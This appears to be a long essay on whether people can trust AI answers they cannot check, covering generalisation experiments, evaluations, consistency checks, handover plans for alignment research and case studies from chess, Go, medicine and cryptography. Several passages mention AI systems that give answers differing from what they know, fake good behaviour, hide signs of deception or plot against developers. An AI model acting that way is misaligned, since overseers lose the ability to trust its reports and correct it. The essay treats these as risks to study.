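### Deferring to a superintelligence

Bostrom's principle that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible would require carrying trust further than any of these cases, because he applies it to the kind of question that has no agreed outcome. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, he discusses what goals to give such a system. He thinks people would probably choose badly, because every earlier age held moral views that now look mistaken and ours is unlikely to be the exception. So he suggests leaving much of the choice to the superintelligence, for example by having it work out what people would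 want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

He doesn't rest this on a track record. By his definition, a superintelligence greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, so premises 1 and 2 are almost automatically true of any system that meets it. The difficulty is recognising such a system. Proofs, forecasts and inventions could show that a system is far ahead of people on checkable questions. We would still need to know whether that ability extends to moral judgment, and McGrath's argument suggests that nobody could verify this.

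The principle also concerns what the system believes, but people see only its outputs. A system with bad goals could know the right answer and give a different one. Bostrom recognizes this and discusses letting people review a plan before the system carries it out.

A defender of the principle can correctly point out that nobody has calibrated human moral judgment either. This removes one reason to prefer our own verdicts without giving us a reason to prefer the machine's.

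### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

A recent theorem identifies questions on which a trusted system is bound to do worse than the people who trust it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that may either answer a question or say "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
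- A group of people trust a system if every one of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A proof adapted from arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. In the simplest case, the system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The proof uses a program G that first runs A on the question of whether G will eventually stop. G then runs forever if A answers yes, and stops immediately if A answers anything else.

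A is wrong if it says that G stops, because G then runs forever, and wrong if it says that G runs forever, because G then stops. If A is accurate, it must therefore say "don't know", and G then stops. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that G stops, an answer A can never give.

Developers can train a new version of A that handles G, but the same trick produces another program that the new version can't handle. Allowing for probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and whose stated probabilities are within 25 percentage points of the true ones. For every such system, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always declines to answer about it.

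The person's advantage comes entirely from trusting A. Their proof assumes that A is accurate, so if A is not, the conclusion may be false. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people generally reason better than machines. They also stress that their result concerns the worst case, so an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The main theorem leaves most of the case for deference intact. Under the main definition, one false answer makes a system inaccurate, so the theorem doesn't apply to chess engines, medical software or anything else that is right 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, no track record could establish that a system is accurate in that sense. The theorem is also about questions the system doesn't answer, so the proof gives no reason to doubt the answers an accurate system does give.

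## Evidence on whether AI skill carries over to questions that are hard to check

Nobody can measure a system's error rate on questions that nobody can check, but researchers can get indirect evidence from questions whose answers they know. They treat some of these questions as uncheckable while training a system, then use the known answers to measure how well it did on them. This lets them test premise 2, that the record is evidence about the question at hand, at least when people can check both the record and the question.

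### Hiding the answers

The usual experiment compares three scores on the hidden questions. The floor is the score of a system without the training under study. The ceiling is its score when it trains on questions like the hidden ones, with correct answers. The transfer score belongs to a system that trained only on the questions the researchers treated as checkable. The share of the possible improvement that carried over is:

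(transfer score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 40%, a ceiling of 80% and a transfer score of 70%, three quarters of the improvement carried over.

Two early experiments gave hopeful results. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested supervision by a less capable system by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, mistakes included. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to stand by its confident answers, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers to standard language tasks. It recovered far less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on easy exam questions often did about as well on hard questions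 as models trained on hard ones.

These models had already read vast amounts of text by people who could answer the hard questions, so the training may only have brought out knowledge they already had. No such text exists for questions that no human has answered. The experiments also relied on hidden answers that somebody could still check, so they won't detect any important difference between checkable and uncheckable questions, just as nobody can measure the last term of the bound on transfer.

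### A weather model that never saw a strong storm

Weather forecasting avoids the first of these problems, because researchers can control all of a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an AI model trained on past weather to predict the state of the whole atmosphere a few hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to the following days.

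The team trained FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015 and varied only which samples it saw:

- One version saw everything.
- One never saw a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above. The team removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm).
- One lost the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, so that the team could tell whether a failure came simply from having less data.
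- Two lost the strong storms of a single ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

The team trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested them all on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The model kept most of its skill when trained without strong storms. It forecast ordinary global weather and weak storms as well as the full version did. It also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well, because the large-scale winds that steer them are not rare.

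However, the version trained without strong storms could not forecast how strong storms would get. Hurricane Lee reached Category 5 in 2023, and almost all the forecasts from the versions trained on such storms reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version without them had Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering to a much more moderate strength. When the team started this version from a storm already stronger than anything in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Sun and colleagues call this the worst type of error for people making urgent decisions, because the model forecasts a moderate storm instead of a devastating one and gives no sign that anything is wrong. The version that lost data at random did fine, so the missing storms caused the failure rather than the smaller training set.

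The versions whose training data left out strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better on that basin's Category 5 storms. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from there roughly matched the full version. Tropical storms work in the same way across these basins, so skill carried over from one to another. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help the model with tropical ones, even though their pressure often falls just as low. A different physical process drives them, so a low pressure reading means something different there.

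The full version was a reasonable guide to the strength of a Category 5 storm, while the version trained without strong storms was dangerously wrong. Both had equally good records on ordinary weather, so a user could have told them apart in advance only by knowing what was in the training data.

Even a success on an unprecedented case can mislead people about what a model can do. In April 2024 a storm dropped about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, nearly twice the highest figure for that area in the training data of two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS. Five days ahead, both models forecast close to the right amount. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The models seem to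 have learned from those storms, and the team found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. An observer who knew only about the Dubai forecast might conclude that the models can predict events more extreme than any in their training data.

This evidence is less direct than the FourCastNet experiment. Retraining such large models from scratch without the similar storms would have taken too much computing power, so the team partially retrained them and traced which regions influenced their predictions.

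Newer AI models have improved, but they still predict a storm's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with a leading physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. The best AI model predicted location more accurately for about 90% of the storms, but it tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that outperforms specialised systems on strength as well. Its developers gave it more information about strength by training it on a dedicated cyclone database in addition to the usual atmospheric data, so they did not have to rely on its general skill at weather forecasting carrying over.

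### Training on mathematics, testing on conversation

Language models pose a similar problem. Developers have greatly improved them through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. This works for mathematics and code, but a request for advice or an essay has no correct answer to check against. For those requests, developers usually train a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human preferences and scores each response.

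Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how much each kind of training helps with the other kind of task. They started from a small language model with four billion parameters and gave every version the same number of training questions, changing only the type of question and the source of the reward. Then they tested all the versions on mathematics and on open-ended conversation. These are some of their scores, in percent:

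| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with an answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation scores by 45% as much as training on conversation did on one test, and by 71% as much on the other. But an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored almost the same on conversation as the one trained on mathematics. When Yin and colleagues gave the model trained on conversation further training on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed.

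Skill carried over better from conversation to mathematics than the reverse. The model trained on conversation was never shown a correct answer to a mathematics problem during this training, yet it did about as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself detect some signs of sound reasoning.

The conversation scores measure how often another AI model, acting as judge, prefers a response to a rival one, not whether the advice in it is right. A second judge ranked the versions in the same order on AlpacaEval but gave the best one a score of only 21.9%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how skill at writing responses that judges like carries over, but weaker evidence about how skill at being right carries over to questions nobody can check. The models were also small and answered in a single turn without extended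 reasoning.

Other researchers try to make open-ended tasks checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns them into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check whether the model picked the better response. This makes the reward easy to compute, but people or models still have to decide which response is better, and the method can't supply knowledge they lack.

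### Proofs and research work in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics in bulk. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October manuscripts the day after posting them. Three is only a minimum for the number with errors, since hardly anyone could have read all 722 by then.

Because answers in mathematics can be checked, developers can reward right ones during training and discard wrong ones afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a system solves one hard problem in ten. Given 100 problems and a reliable check, it would produce about ten usable proofs. If it did equally well on 100 questions whose answers can't be checked, it would produce 100 answers, about 90 of them wrong, and nobody could tell which to trust. A system with a long list of published proofs may therefore still have a high failure rate.

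Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to measure performance on work that is harder to check by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that ordinary benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for those benchmarks. In an earlier attempt in February, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it from his own job. By October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's grading scheme.

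In November the group tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution whenever one AI model judges another's answers.

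Skill is uneven even among tasks that are easy to grade. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also found strong results where success is easy to check and weaker ones elsewhere. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

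The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they started further behind. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Despite their performance on 27-hour software tasks, these models were not ready to judge philosophy in November 2026, though the trend means they may be soon.

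The gap between mathematics and research work has several possible causes. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context and use tools, and developers have put more effort into mathematics and programming. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress in those two fields and warned that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. The effects of effort and checkability are hard to separate, because developers chose those fields partly for their checkable answers.

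Tests that rely on human judgement also face the problem that Sarah McGrath raised about moral advisers, because a model that was better than people at judging philosophical arguments would lose points for disagreeing with people. Such tests are informative while models are clearly worse than people, but become much less informative as models overtake them.

### Looking for contradictions

Even when nobody knows the right answer to a question, it may be possible to show that a system's answers cannot all be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in models' answers on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

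Rotating a chess position with no pawns and no castling rights produces an equivalent position, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction, so an engine should give both the same value. Leela Chess Zero, although superhuman, sometimes gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. In a legal test, an AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

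A contradiction gives a minimum size for the error. If an engine gives two equivalent positions the values a and b, and the true value is t, then

|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b|

At least one of the two values must therefore be wrong by half the difference or more. If an engine rates one version +0.6 and the other −0.4, on a scale from −1 to +1, it is off by at least 0.5 on one of them, and an observer can know this without being able to play chess.

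Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster who knows nothing can give every yes-or-no question a probability of 50%, and their probabilities that an event will and won't happen will always add up to 100%. These tests can also miss systematic errors. For example, a Go program that wrongly treats a ring of stones as safe is likely to make the same mistake however the board is rotated. Training a system to pass consistency tests may remove its contradictions without correcting the beliefs behind them.

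### Cheap checks and costly ones

Some answers can be checked, but only with a lot of work. An expert might need a day to read a proof that an AI model can score in a second. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when a quick, unreliable check is good enough.

Suppose the cheap check gives each answer a score w, which is the probability that the answer is correct. If a costly check costs 1, accepting a wrong answer costs a, and rejecting a correct answer costs b, the three options have these average costs:

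- accept without further checking: a × (1 − w)
- reject without further checking: b × w
- pay for the costly check: 1

The best choice is to accept the answer, reject it or pay for an expensive check, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as paying for 20 expensive checks, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as paying for five. People should then accept answers that the cheap check scores above 0.95, reject those it scores below 0.2, and pay for the expensive check in between. The cheap check saves money only if it often gives scores near 0 or 1. If it gives every answer the same score, it may be right on average but doesn't help people decide which answers to accept.

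In practice nobody knows beforehand whether the scores are accurate, so Kiyani and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. It also sends a small random share of the confidently scored answers to the thorough check. Otherwise the quick check could keep accepting bad answers with confident scores, and nobody would find out.

On small Sudoku puzzles, a language model solved 44.2% with the resource-intensive check at every step and 43.1% with the new method, which needed 46% fewer of those checks. With the lightweight check alone, it solved 33.6%. The savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight check's scores were less decisive. There the method reached 60% accuracy with two resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem.

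The method's guarantee covers errors only on average over all the answers. Suppose the guarantee is that at most 10% of wrong answers will be accepted without an expert check. If a tenth of the wrong answers are of one unusual kind, the method could accept all of those and still meet the guarantee, provided it sent all the others to an expert. Its reliability also comes entirely from the expert check, so it lets experts cover more answers but can't help with a question that no expert could settle.

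### Handing over work that nobody can check

Some AI safety researchers expect that people will nevertheless have to hand such work to AI. They mostly have in mind *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of this research is hard to check, and AI may soon do it much faster than people. Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt have each proposed a way to hand it over, but they disagree about what trust in the AI should be based on.

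In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith separates empirical research, whose experiments give results people can examine, from conceptual research, where people mostly have to judge arguments. He hopes to automate the empirical work first and use its findings to evaluate and improve AI systems that do conceptual work. People could do this by examining how a system produced an answer as well as the answer itself.

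Clymer argued in 2025 that people can rely on a chain of small steps. Developers would train AI agents to update their views on new evidence as careful people do, and check that the agents aren't faking good behaviour. Agents that can do three months of a person's work, for example, would then build and check agents that can do six months of it, and so on. Each generation would have to trust the next only slightly beyond what it had been able to test. Clymer thinks the main job for humans is to make sure the first agents aren't faking.

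Critics object that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones will reward agents for the arguments they like. They also warn that training an agent until it stops showing signs of deception may only teach it to hide them. Errors could also build up. If each of ten steps independently had a 95% chance of preserving good judgement, the whole chain would have only about a 60% chance. Clymer replies that faithful agents would look for and correct such errors, which is plausible if they can recognise them.

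Greenblatt considers a more complete handover in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* The AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside dangers and make strategic decisions, while people kept control of long-term choices about values. Greenblatt thinks a rushed handover would be hugely risky and that more time for safety work would be much better, but that such a handover is probably the best available strategy if people can't get that time.

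Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, probably no smarter than the best human experts, because such systems are easier to oversee and less likely to plot against their developers. The hope is that good enough first systems will make their successors safer and wiser. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but says it is unclear how it would work or how hard it would be. Given a good start and a lead of about a month, Greenblatt thinks the chance that the systems manage the risks is perhaps more than 90%.

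Clymer and Greenblatt also disagree about what remains to be done once a system is not deceiving anyone. Clymer expects an honest agent that reasons as carefully as people do to perform about as well as they would. Greenblatt mostly sets aside deception and systems that behave differently in tests as separate problems, but still sees a serious difficulty because systems also need good judgement where feedback is poor or absent, on tasks far from any that people could check.

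The weather experiments support Greenblatt on this point. FourCastNet's forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken involved no deception. The model had learned well from the storms in its training data, but what it learned didn't apply to stronger ones. The experiment doesn't refute Clymer's small steps, because it tested a large jump by removing storms of Category 3 and above from the training data and then testing the model on Category 5. But developers can improve a weather model by adding real storms at each strength, whereas in Clymer's chain the agents themselves would have to provide much of the feedback on the hardest questions.

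Carlsmith's plan depends less on that kind of extrapolation, but it needs AI to help people build better ways of evaluating AI. METR gave models a similar task in November 2026, and its staff found none of the models' designs useful.

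## Telling insight from error in a baffling output

Even if a system is better than people at some task and its record bears on the question at hand, one of its answers may look wrong to competent judges. According to premise 3 of the argument for deference, such an answer is more likely to be an insight than an error. Whether that is true depends on how often the system errs and how much more likely its errors are to baffle people than its sound answers are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two.

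### What bafflement does to a good record

Take an invented chess engine whose sound moves baffle experts 2% of the time and whose errors baffle them 50% of the time. (The other half of its errors look perfectly natural.) If e is the share of its moves that are errors, then

P(sound | baffling) = 0.02 × (1 − e) / [0.02 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e]

With an error rate of 1%, 10,000 moves include 9,900 sound moves and 100 errors. If 2% of sound moves and 50% of errors baffle the experts, they will be baffled by 198 sound moves and 50 errors, so a baffling move has about an 80% chance of being sound. With an error rate of 5%, they will be baffled by 190 sound moves and 250 errors, and the chance drops to about 43%.

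A good track record helps least in judging an engine's baffling moves. An engine can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong on more than half of the moves that baffle experts. This happens if those moves make up only 4.4% of the total but contain half the errors. The engine is then right about 97% of the time when its moves make sense to the experts.

The calculation is easier in odds. An error is 25 times as likely to baffle as a sound move, so bafflement divides the odds that a move is sound by 25. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 4 to 1, and odds of 19 to 1 become worse than even. For this engine, premise 3 is true only if fewer than one move in 26 is an error. Being 95% sure that a baffling move is sound requires an error rate of no more than about 0.2%. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take about 1,400 checked moves without an error.

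These figures depend on the observer's skill. Suppose 60% of the engine's sound moves and 70% of its errors baffle a novice. At the 5% error rate, a move that baffles the novice has about a 94% chance of being sound. Bafflement is weak evidence of error here because sound moves baffle the novice almost as often as errors do. The same record gives a novice more reason than an expert to trust a baffling move. A novice who learns that the experts are baffled too should switch to the experts' figure.

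The 2% and the 50% are invented, and for most real systems nobody has measured the equivalents. Researchers could measure them for chess by asking grandmasters which of an engine's moves baffle them, then checking all the moves with a stronger engine. The error rate should also come from positions like the one at hand. For example, KataGo's overall record would be the wrong number to use when it ignores a ring of stones that is about to be captured.

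### A bug in the first game against Kasparov

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, searched between 100 million and 200 million positions per second, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. It began the match with a poor record against Kasparov, having lost to him the year before, and it lost the first game too. Near the end of that game, already in a bad position, it played a rook move on move 44 that lost at once and had no visible point.

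Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, explained the move in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. He writes that Deep Blue was going to play a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play the losing one. The same bug, in the program's time management, had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game. A member of the team fixed it that night. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt and other posters quote the passages in a forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*

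Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's creators, gave the forecaster Nate Silver a slightly different account for his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Campbell said the machine had been unable to choose a move and had fallen back on a fail-safe that picked one at random. The two creators disagree about whether Deep Blue had already settled on a better move, but both describe a malfunction.

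In Nate Silver's telling, Kasparov and his team puzzled over the move that evening and found that the more natural rook move also lost in the long run. They concluded that Deep Blue had seen that far ahead. Kasparov took the strange move for a sign of superior intelligence, which shook his confidence for the rest of the match. The story has spread widely, and Boyd tells most of it as fact in the radio essay *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*

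Kasparov denies that the move had this effect on him, and the evidence that it did is thin. Hyatt had never seen Kasparov say anything of the kind, and thought Kasparov lost the last game through an ordinary slip in the opening. On this evidence, Hyatt himself is the clearest case of an expert taking the bug for deep calculation. He at first dismissed the idea of a random move as nonsense, and another poster recalls him suggesting that the losing move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would imply an incredibly deep search. He changed his mind when someone quoted Hsu.

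Even a much better track record would have been little help in judging this move. Deep Blue's wins were evidence about its search and evaluation of positions, which the bug bypassed.

People sometimes confuse this malfunction in game one with the dispute over game two, where the surprising moves were good chess. Kasparov expected the machine to go after a pawn with its queen. Instead it exchanged pawns and then placed a bishop where it shut out his counterplay. He found this so unlike a computer that he suspected human help. The chess writer Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, reports that the top engines of 2015 all chose the same pawn exchange. Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt quotes, shows that the machine rated the queen move highest until it had searched for about three minutes. That move's value then dropped from 0.55 of a pawn to 0.32, and the bishop move replaced it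 at 0.37. Hyatt's own program made the same switch within half a minute on old hardware.

### AlphaGo when winning and when losing

AlphaGo puzzled commentators in 2016 by playing *slack* moves, which gave up points that any professional would have taken. It did this mostly when it was ahead, because it chose the move with the highest estimated probability of winning rather than the one with the highest average final margin in points.

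Suppose one move wins by nine points on average but has a 6% risk of losing a complicated fight, while another settles the fight and wins by a point and a half, with a 1% risk of losing. AlphaGo would choose the second, although it looks weak to anyone counting points. So its slack moves were often a sign that it was winning.

In the fourth game against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol played move 78, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's in the centre. Hassabis said at the time that AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79, when its estimated chance of winning was 70%, and that the estimate fell only at around move 87. From move 87 to move 101 AlphaGo played a series of moves that only lost points, and it later resigned.

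The same objective helps explain these moves. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning gains nothing by losing by less. Suppose it is behind, and a quiet move gives it a 10% chance of winning, while a crude threat wins outright if the opponent overlooks it and otherwise leaves an 8% chance. If the opponent fails to answer the threat in 5% of the program's simulations, the program estimates its chance at 5% + 95% × 8%, or 12.6%. It plays the threat, a professional answers easily, and the real chance is now 8%. On the next turn, the same calculation leads it to make another threat. Programs that relied on random simulations were known for collapsing like this.

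A viewer who had learned from the earlier games that AlphaGo could give up points and still win might have wrongly excused moves 87 to 101 of game four on the same grounds. The program's estimate of its own chances would have helped distinguish the two cases, because it stayed high during the earlier slack moves and collapsed in game four. But viewers couldn't see the estimate, and between moves 79 and 87 it was wrongly high. AlphaGo's objective also doesn't explain the original error, which was a misjudgment of Lee's wedge.

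Knowing how one program behaves can mislead people about the next. In the interview with Lantz, Morse explains that KataGo also takes the expected score into account, so it no longer plays slack moves. When KataGo gives up points in a winning position, the old explanation, that the program considers only its chance of winning, doesn't apply.

### Shin Jinseo and the third move

Shin Jinseo had ten years of experience with superhuman programs when he played KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. A two-stone handicap gave him a lead of about 18 points before KataGo moved. KataGo's first move in the first game, recorded as move 3, approached one of his corners from unusually far away.

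羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Shin as saying that the move was completely unexpected, that all his preparation vanished within two moves and that he wanted to ask to restart the game. As Morse remembers a later interview, Shin thought the move meant KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves. He played too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it by attacking. After a small slip at move 90, he had to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre. He failed and eventually resigned.

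His reading was reasonable. KataGo has a handicap mode, trained for opponents who search less than it does, in which it makes more aggressive and unusual moves. Morse, who was watching, also assumed that the mode was on, but the organisers had left it off. Morse considers the move astoundingly unlikely without that mode. The small amount of randomness in KataGo's search could in theory have produced the move, but Morse suspects that something very unusual happened.

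Nobody has shown that the move was bad, so it isn't another Deep Blue bug. Shin's mistake was to infer a plan from the move and change his own play to suit it. A sound move, a fluke and a trap would all have looked the same to him, and only a trap would have justified the change.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes this as a general handicap for people who play against AI. When a program starts a fight or leaves its own weak group undefended, the opponent feels almost certain that the program has a continuation ready, which affects their nerves and strategy. These players now accept Premise 3 by reflex, and this puts them at a disadvantage even when the premise is usually right.

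Shin chose a simpler plan for the second game. He filled a corner with a long sequence he had memorised, much of it from KataGo's own analysis, which left the program less room to catch up. KataGo attacked in the middle game and Shin thought for a while that he was losing, but he read his way out and won by four and a half points. According to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), no professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before, even with a handicap. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Viewers who let their own copies think for longer got different moves in the fight, although Morse hesitates to call KataGo's moves mistakes.

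The third game was easier for Shin, who won by 11.5 points (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). Morse estimates that Shin gave up about seven points of his starting lead, much of it deliberately, to keep the position simple. These were slack moves like AlphaGo's, and a viewer counting points could easily have mistaken them for errors.

### Asthma patients at low risk

In games, a move that raises the chance of winning is a good move, but elsewhere a system can correctly answer the question its developers trained it on and still give terrible advice.

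Rich Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes the standard example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

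A separate program, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This baffled the researchers, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The doctors on the project explained that the hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. Without that explanation, a charitable reader might have taken the rule as evidence of an undiscovered protective effect.

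Suppose, using invented numbers, that asthma patients have a 20% risk of dying under ordinary care and a 5% risk in intensive care, while other patients have an 11% risk. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, their recorded risk will be 5%, lower than that of other patients. A model that learns this pattern will make correct predictions, and they will still be correct when researchers check them on more records from the same hospitals. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because of those predictions, their risk will rise to 20%.

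The low rating was a correct prediction for patients with asthma who received intensive care, but the decision concerned patients who might not receive it. The rating was therefore neither a hidden insight about asthma nor a statistical error, and more accurate predictions of the same kind would not have helped with the decision.

The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had found that problem only because the other program produced readable rules, and the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues built a model that people could inspect, in which the log-odds of death are a sum:

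β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each f is a curve or small map that shows how one feature of the patient, or a pair of features, changes the risk. Doctors can inspect and edit each one. The asthma effect appeared again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque ones, so the hospitals would have lost almost no accuracy by using a model that let them see the problem.

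### Three unexplained choices by code makers

For outsiders, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has often been the human equivalent of an opaque expert AI. It is extremely good at making and breaking codes, and it rarely gives reasons. Cryptographers have argued for decades over three sets of unexplained numbers linked to it, and the answer turned out to be very different for each.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with the NSA's involvement. It relies on eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Neither organisation explained how the designers had chosen the entries, and critics suspected a trapdoor. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and tracking how the differences spread. DES resisted it surprisingly well, and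 would have been far weaker with random tables. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known of the method 20 years earlier and had kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA.

That strongly vindicates the unexplained design of the S-boxes, because Biham and Shamir's evidence didn't depend on the word of IBM or the NSA. But it covers only the S-boxes. The same standard had a weakness that critics had correctly identified from the start, its 56-bit key. The NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days by trying the possibilities.

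Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers that became an American standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but very hard to work out which number somebody used. Writing x( ) for a point's first coordinate and s for the generator's secret state, each round works like this:

- r = x(s × P)
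- output = x(r × Q), without its first 16 bits
- new s = x(r × P)

The standard gave P and Q but no account of where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that somebody could have chosen them so that P = d × Q for a known number d. That person could then take an output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits to recover the point r × Q, and multiply it by d. The result is r × P, which gives the next state and every later output. The method was also much slower than its rivals, so it had no obvious advantage to explain the choice.

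Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of doing this. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The standards body withdrew the method the following year. Nobody has published d, but most cryptographers believe the NSA has it.

By 2006 the story of the S-boxes was well known, and it encouraged people to trust the NSA's next odd choice. The story showed that the NSA knew things outsiders didn't, but the agency would also need that kind of knowledge to build a backdoor. When an expert may have its own aims, evidence of its skill supports charitable and hostile explanations of an odd choice about equally.

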